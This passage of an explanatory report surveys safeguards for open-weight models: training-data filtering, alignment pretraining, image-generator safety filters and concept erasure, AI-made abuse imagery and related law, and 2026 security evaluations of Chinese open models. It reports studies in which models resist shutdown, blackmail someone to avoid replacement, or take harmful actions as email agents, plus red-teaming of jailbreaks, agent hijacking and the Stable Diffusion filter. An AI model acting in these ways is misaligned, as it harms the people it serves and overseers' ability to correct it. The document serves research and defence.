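The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards. To test that difficulty, Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to erase a subject from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining.

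Token removal made refusal training easier, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to have trouble recognising requests about it. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

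Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. That distinction is enough for a model to refuse a whole subject, but the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer that filters out two subjects may therefore struggle to give the model different rules for each.

### How durable is the gap?

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a much less encouraging result for filtering alone. They also tested it on medical knowledge, measuring how many tokens of fine-tuning a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Models of about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. The models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted fine-tuning after 300 million tokens.

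The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models, subjects and tests were different. Predicting medical papers depends partly on their style and common vocabulary, which a model can probably pick up quickly, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of specific facts. The 300-million-token figure comes from one set of models on one test, so a developer can't assume that the effect of its own filter will last as long.

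Glarou and Jaggi also improved on filtering by adding one step after every 50 ordinary training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This raised the fine-tuning needed to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much as with document filtering alone. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the increase over document filtering was only threefold. Unlike hardened training, which starts from a finished model, this method is part of the model's original training.

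General text prediction worsened only slightly, but the 1-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone. The growth with size is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data, and someone with the right material could easily supply that much text.

### What developers say about their own filtering

OpenAI disclosed more about how it filtered gpt-oss's training data than most developers do. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

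OpenAI tested whether the cut had worked by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. OpenAI first removed both models' refusals. The models performed about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect. One likely reason is that half of a large biology collection still covers most of the subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a narrower subject completely. OpenAI also saw a possible advantage in the result, since adding more biology text to gpt-oss might not give an attacker quick gains either.

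Developers rarely publish details of how they filter training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Moonshot likewise says that it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but does not give these details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another new language model, says that the developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

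*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Defining what to exclude is easier when the data is labelled by species than when a filter has to judge ordinary prose.

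### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use harmful information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a research abstract that contained the answer, and the models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

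This matters more now that models routinely search the web. The researchers suggest that a model adds little when a person could easily find the information by searching for it directly. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a long task in which the model must also combine and apply what it finds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but for this reason recommends using it alongside others.

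Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A model must understand how a software flaw works to repair it, and the same understanding helps someone exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Removing everything about software flaws from the training data would make a coding model worse at writing secure code, and coding is one of the main reasons people download these models.

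Researchers also do not know exactly which text produces which ability. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A model could learn a dangerous subject in the same way, from fragments that the filter misses, or it might work out the missing facts from permitted ones.

Filters also make mistakes. The best classifier Rathi and Radford built disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they added slightly more errors at random, filtering became much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more text, but the model then also loses more ordinary knowledge. Filtering is even harder when web text is in many languages, and all the results above come from models trained mostly on English.

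The tests also covered only small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In the experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as the models got larger, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful in its prompt.

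Finally, filtering can't be applied to a finished model. A company that builds on Qwen or Kimi inherits the knowledge already in the weights, and the only complete remedy is to train a new model from scratch. A developer that starts with a filtered model can release those weights publicly and train the missing knowledge into a second version for trusted users. Rathi and Radford found that adding the knowledge back should be fairly efficient for the developer.

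### Adding text about good conduct

Training data also affects how a model behaves. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. A model acting as an AI assistant might imitate those systems. Alignment pretraining is meant to prevent this by adding or selecting text so that the model learns good conduct early.

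In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary data and one on data from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news stories, papers and film plots, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI in these documents always behaved badly for one version and always behaved well for the other.

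The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action always offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

| Training data | Scenarios that matched the added documents | Scenarios with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
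| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to scenarios the added documents hadn't covered. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding the documents in only the last 1% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so a developer doesn't have to start from scratch.

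These were simple two-option questions, however, and choosing the right option is easier than behaving well through a long task.

### How long the effect lasts

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Early training on examples of misconduct may have made the behavior easier to correct later.

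OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI then trained the model to reason by reinforcement learning, without any safety training, to isolate the documents' effect. The models still ranked in the expected order on the original questions, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, good and bad examples mostly led to similar scores. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither made a significant difference on average.

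Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used texts about Claude's written principles and stories about AI behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a fictional test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. They report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documents gave more detailed reasons for good conduct, which may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's result, but the two companies also used different models and tests.

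Experiments on open-weight models suggest that training on documents works best when combined with matching fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first showed this with a toy example in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. After identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political positions.

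In a more serious test, the model worked as a company's email agent and could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Combining the documents with fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3 32B. With the standard amount of fine-tuning data, neither came close alone. With much more data that included written reasoning, fine-tuning alone matched the combination on Qwen3.

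Developers who build on an open-weight model control its later training, which can reverse the effect of earlier training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this happens in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

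The altered model could still reproduce the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit, so a questionnaire would have missed the change. A downstream company could unintentionally override values learned early if a few of its own examples happened to reward something else.

### Facts and values

Filtering training data is better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than unfiltered ones. In the researchers' own tests on models from one of these studies, filtering didn't consistently help the models resist fine-tuning either.

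Their explanation is that a technical fact appears in few documents, so removing those documents can remove the fact. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. In a partial exception, Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices, but adding good examples reduced them far more. Even those examples didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

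Filtering can still change the values a model expresses when those values depend on what it knows. A developer could deliberately create the kind of gap that Pan and Xu describe in text from the Chinese internet. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, describes pretraining filtering as the most laborious of these methods but says it fundamentally changes what a model knows. It adds that a censor who manipulates public data can also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

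Filtering is hard to undo, which makes it attractive for weapons knowledge but is a drawback when the filtered material covers political events. Someone who downloads a model can notice that it refuses a political question and train the refusal away. To restore a missing event, the user first has to find out that it is missing and then train the model on new data.

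## What is different about open image and video generators?

Most open image generators turn every prompt into some picture, so they have no direct equivalent of the refusal training that teaches chat models to decline requests in words. Their developers have to prevent harmful pictures in other ways. Most of the research and law in this field concerns sexual images of real people and children.

### From a prompt to a picture

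Most of these generators are diffusion models. In training, software mixes a real picture with random noise, and a network learns to tell which part is noise:

x_t = √a_t × x_0 + √(1 − a_t) × ε

Here x_0 is the picture, ε is the noise and a_t is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the step number t rises. At a_t = 0.25, the mixture has half of the original picture and about 0.87 of the noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the caption c, and training reduces the squared error of its guess:

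L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise and, over many steps, subtracts part of the noise the network estimates. A separate network, the text encoder, first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that guides each estimate. Video generators do much the same for many frames together.

A developer can put a control at five points in this process.

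| Place | What the control does | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out harmful pictures | Lasts until someone trains the material back in |
| Text encoder | Compares the prompt with harmful concepts | A separate check works only if the operator runs it |
| Weights | Trains the model not to draw a concept | Comes with the file, but further training can undo it |
| Output check | Scores the finished picture and blocks it | Works only if the operator runs it |
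| Watermark | Marks the picture as AI-made | Depends on whether the mark comes from the weights or a later step |

*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a check that leaves the text encoder unchanged and passes the prompt's embedding through a small extra network. The check then compares the result with whole sets of harmless and harmful concepts, which should give steadier results than comparing it with one harmful concept at a time. The extra network needs little computation, but it is still an add-on to the generator.

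### Stable Diffusion's output checker

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, 12 days after announcing a controlled release for researchers. According to Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, the safety filter was added to the code three days before the public release. It had no documentation, so they worked out its design from the code.

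The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP gives a picture and a good description of it similar embeddings. The filter computes the finished picture's embedding and compares it with 17 fixed embeddings, each made from a short description of an unwanted concept. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

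The cosine similarity of the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 / 25, or 0.96. Identical directions give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The software blacks out a picture if its similarity to any of the 17 concepts exceeds that concept's threshold. The filter also has three "special care" concepts, all depictions of children. If a picture is close to one of these, the filter becomes stricter by lowering the other thresholds.

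Rando and colleagues found that all 17 of the filter's concepts were sexual, so it didn't block violence or gore. Its stricter treatment of pictures of children didn't close this gap, because it only lowered the thresholds for the sexual concepts. The filter also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to catch.

The filter also blocked harmless images. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump near one of the unwanted concepts. Nobody had chosen that association, and few operators would think to test for it.

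Stability AI had published only the embeddings of the concepts, not the words, which the team behind the filter said was to spare users from explicit terms. The secrecy gave little protection, since the researchers recovered 15 of the 17 descriptions exactly and came very close on the other two. But it stopped application developers, who might otherwise have added a second filter, from seeing that the filter didn't cover violence.

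Video is harder to filter than still images. Suppose an image filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, and if the mistakes were independent, the filter would flag at least one frame in 70% of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real rate would be lower, but an operator still can't simply reuse a threshold chosen for single images. A frame-by-frame check also ignores the soundtrack.

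### Cleaning the training data

Rando and colleagues expected that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would prevent more misuse than any output filter. Stability AI tried this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It used a classifier to score pictures for explicit content, dropped those with an estimated probability above 0.1, and trained the model from scratch on the rest. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people. For version 2.1, released the next month, the company continued training with a limit of 0.98, which excludes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly explicit.

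This kind of filtering is probably a weaker barrier than the biology filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. They hoped the cost of specialised documents would discourage people from restoring the missing knowledge, but pictures of adult nudity are neither specialised nor expensive.

Illegal images in the training data are a separate problem. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion captioned image links compiled by the German non-profit LAION. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of the list, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Thiel compared the listed images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and had specialist organisations verify matches, so that the researchers did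 not have to view them. The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

That is about one entry in 1.8 million, and the true number could be higher because fingerprints mostly detect images that investigators already know. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. The removed links included the 1,008 confirmed ones.

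Cleaning the list helps future developers and stops the list from directing people to abuse images. It does not change models already trained on the old version. A new model trained on the cleaned list may still be unsafe, because image generators can combine things they learned from different pictures.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

A developer can try to remove one concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style, from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this by reversing a step that image generators normally use to follow prompts.

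In ordinary use, the software asks the network for two noise guesses, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

guess = ε_θ(x_t, t) + w × [ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)]

A larger w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. To erase a concept c, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original network, written ε_θ*, and trains a second copy to produce the following guess whenever the prompt names the concept:

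target = ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η × [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

The minus sign steers the picture away from the concept, and η sets how strongly. If one number in the guess is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, ordinary generation with w = 2 gives 0.8, while the erasure target with η = 1 is −0.1. Training reduces the squared difference between the second copy's guess and the target. The developer needs no pictures of the concept, because the target is computed from the original network's guesses.

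The erasure objective controls what the model draws when a prompt names the concept, but doesn't require the model to lose the ability to draw that concept. Preference training has the same weakness in text models. In 2023, Pham and colleagues examined seven erasure methods and found that none had fully removed its target.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method might work. It might interfere with how a prompt guides the picture, or it might make the concept itself less likely to appear under any conditions. Only the second is true erasure, but tests that rely on prompts alone can fail to distinguish the two, so a model may pass them while still being able to produce the concept.

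Fine-tuning can also undo erasure by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned models on pictures unrelated to the erased concept, and in some cases the concept came back. Guo and colleagues found that refusals in text models can be lost in the same way. A company that fine-tunes a model with an erased concept on its own product photos should therefore repeat the original tests.

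Erasure still helps companies that run image services reduce accidental nudity, since their customers can't change the weights. It has a poor record of protecting models that users can download.

### What developers ship now

Casper and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of six image and video model families that earlier research had linked to deepfakes (fake pictures or videos of real people). Two mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, in three sentences or fewer. None mentioned training to resist tampering, tests of harmful fine-tuning, a staged release or any way of tracing altered copies. The review, from October 2025, covers only what developers documented, but it gives no sign that open image models had better protection than open text models.

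Some developers add watermarks. The original Stable Diffusion code put an invisible mark on each picture after generation, so pictures carried the mark only if the operator ran that step. A developer can instead train the model to produce marked pictures. This method lasts longer, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common changes to an open-weight model made such marks undetectable.

A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. A mark that survives helps investigators and newsrooms more than it helps the person shown in a fake nude, who is harmed even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

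### The documented harm

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them taken down, publishes the most detailed figures. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024.

The number of AI-generated still images fell while the number of videos rose. The IWF's totals imply that it found about 7,000 AI-generated images in 2024, and its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 for 2025, about a third fewer. The charity suggests that some offenders switched from images to video as video tools became more accessible. It doesn't record such switches, but its analysts say they have seen them.

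Still images have since increased again. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 for those six months and 4,512 for 2025, slightly fewer than the IWF's earlier count for that year. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The 40% increase overstates the longer trend because 2025 was a low year for still images, but the IWF still found almost as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2024.

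These numbers measure what the charity found, which depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. AI-generated files are also still a small part of the problem. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that AI-generated videos made up 3,443 of the 63,682 criminal videos the charity assessed in 2025 (5.4%). However, 65% of them were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

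*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) cites the charity's observation that offenders prefer open models because they work offline, where a company has little chance to moderate or detect anything. Many of the pictures show real children. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions a web page linking to altered models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims.

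Children also report fake sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 such reports to a British removal service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The service includes any image that a child believes is fake, so some may have been made with ordinary editing software.

For adults, the clearest evidence concerns the tools used to make the images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Many, but not all, showed signs of a sexual purpose, so the download count isn't a count of intimate images.

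Closed services cause this harm too. In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok after users made large numbers of sexualised images of real people.

### Laws aimed at the tool

Most laws on AI-generated sexual images punish people who make or share them. Britain has gone further and made some of the generators illegal.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of model weights counts. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026, although making the images was already illegal.

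The wording suits open models, because police could act on an altered model found on a suspect's computer without proving that it had produced a particular picture. Prosecutors would still have to show what someone made or adapted the model for. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images and won't criminalise AI developers. A hosting company also isn't liable if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out.

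Testing a model for this ability poses a legal problem, because a successful test may create an illegal image. Section 111 lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, with conditions and fees. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers' protection comes from the regulations, not the section itself. The section doesn't require anyone to test, and the IWF points out that companies have no legal duty to run safety tests before release or to share the results.

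Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been an offence since 29 June 2026 to make or supply a "nudification" tool, which creates fake intimate images of a person. The maximum sentence is three years. Unlike the offence covering child abuse images, it doesn't punish possession alone. The test is what a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied for, so the offence probably excludes a general image model but includes a variant advertised for undressing people.

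A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the person's consent. The section doesn't list those steps. An online service could block prompts, check outputs and close accounts, but someone who publishes weights can do little after the upload. Courts may have to decide whether filtering the training data or erasing nudity from the model would be enough, since erasure doesn't last well. The Home Office advised police on the offence in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

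Britain also punishes individual users. On 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force the offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult and asking someone else to create one.

The United States has concentrated on publication. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required covered websites and apps to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't ban image generators, and a person who makes a fake image but never publishes or threatens to publish it falls outside its main offences.

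Negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to ban "nudifier" systems under the AI Act and to give companies until 2 December to comply. The IWF notes that AI-generated child abuse imagery is legal in some member states, and that a proposed directive would criminalise making and distributing it.

### What hosting platforms have removed

Platforms can act faster than courts, and payment companies can pressure them to do so. Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. Civitai had hosted most of the variants counted in *Deepfakes on Demand*.

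The ban moved at least some of the supply elsewhere. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to another platform. People who had already downloaded a model kept their copies.

The ban may still have made many of the models harder to find. Reporters found 5,000, about a seventh of the 35,000 variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, although they would not have found every copy. Comparing downloads across all the main platforms before and after a ban would measure its effect better than counting the files removed. The rise in the IWF's figures doesn't show whether the ban worked, because they cover child abuse images and don't show where an offender got the model.

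## How well guarded are the leading open models of 2026?

In published tests, the leading open models of 2026 often refuse openly malicious requests but rarely refuse technical attack work. Most of these tests concern cybersecurity. They also leave the models' trained refusals in place, but someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed three weeks later. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding a filter. The results therefore apply to self-hosted copies of the model, and Z.ai's own service may behave differently.

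CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Many cybersecurity tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

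The second test used a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct.

The third test used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. In each task, the model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and has to write code that exploits it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, although each could run to 300 messages.

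The model's refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on the purpose the user states. That is partly unavoidable, because a security team may need an exploit to check whether its own systems are vulnerable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had declined to help.

Ten tasks involving one piece of software are a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks at random would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

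CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers had added. This is a fair comparison of what each product allows, but it doesn't show which models have better refusal training, because filters may have done some of the blocking.

CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because it used only prompts and did not test a version of the model with the refusals removed. This matters most for the 30 malicious requests, since someone who removed the refusals could get answers to the ones GLM-5.2 declined. Removing them would not change the refusal rate on the exploit tasks, which was already zero.

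GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email, calendar event or document trick an AI agent into working for an attacker. None of the public attacks succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as American closed ones. Resistance to hijacking protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it, so it is more likely to remain after a download than the model's refusals are.

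### Where evaluators agree and differ

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. As with GLM-5.2, the safeguards didn't stop the model from trying to develop exploits. They also didn't stop it from attacking a simulated company network.

The network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The most capable American models, which the institutes tested with their filters switched off, averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and actions that would normally trigger an alarm carried no penalty.

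On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Attackers using Kimi K3 were therefore still limited by the model's ability, though not by its safeguards. The assessment doesn't cover biology or report how often the model refuses openly malicious requests.

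SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI and CAISI agree about exploit work but appear to differ on biology, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked some questions. They most likely differ because they asked different things. "Dual-use" tasks have legitimate purposes, so a model may accept them while refusing more sensitive questions. CAISI's questions are private, so outsiders can't check this.

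Tests of other models fit the same pattern. The UK's AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, mainly those that required working out how a program works without its source code, but these refusals did not stop AISI from completing its tests. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, 13 attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once.

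Evaluators differ more on how well refusals withstand jailbreaks. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 moderately robust. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports bypassing GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

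These results can all be correct, because the tests used different models and different attacks. CAISI tried only public jailbreaks, while a determined attacker would also try others. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Z.ai, a competitor, has an unsafe model. But Struppek and colleagues work for FAR.AI, a non-profit, and their result for another Chinese model was even worse. FAR.AI has also found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though xAI and Google can still patch their models.

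### How test conditions change the results

Weak safeguards matter more in a capable model, so evaluators need to measure ability correctly. Japan's AI Safety Institute came close to seriously underestimating GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model at first averaged 0.61 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, well below the 2.80 of the older GLM-5.2.

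The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute corrected three settings in its test software, the average rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the highest exploit level in eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of them.

Even the corrected score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can break into a real browser, because the flaws were already public and the institute tested V8 without the browser's other protections. But the first score would have been far more misleading. The institute concluded that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks it, especially when users can change the model's tools and instructions.

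Test scores can also be too high. In a separate test, researchers at Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws they had planted in open-source code. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they reviewed. It sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes supported what it had already found. A high score on familiar code may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would do on a company's private software.

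### Worst-case testing

None of these evaluations measures what a skilled person could get from a model by modifying it. In worst-case testing, a developer tries to measure this before release by making its own model as capable as possible in a dangerous field and comparing the result with what people can already get elsewhere. If the modified model adds little danger, the developer can publish the weights even if it expects people to remove every safeguard.

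OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025, for biology and cybersecurity. The modified model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

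OpenAI asked outside specialists, including the evaluation group METR, to review the study, and reported acting on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The reviewers wanted better supporting software and several attempts per task in all the tests, but OpenAI used these in only some. This criticism is serious because a worst-case test should err towards overestimating the danger, and a weak attempt by the developer makes the model look safer than it is. Japan's experience with GLM-5.3 shows how much a test's set-up can matter.

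Comparing a model with existing open models can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, because the comparison includes every earlier release. After ten such releases, the total increase could be large even though each step was small. Comparing each model with a fixed level of danger avoids this problem. OpenAI's study included both kinds of comparison.

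A worst-case test can also go out of date quickly. According to Z.ai's documentation page for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes on the same page that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

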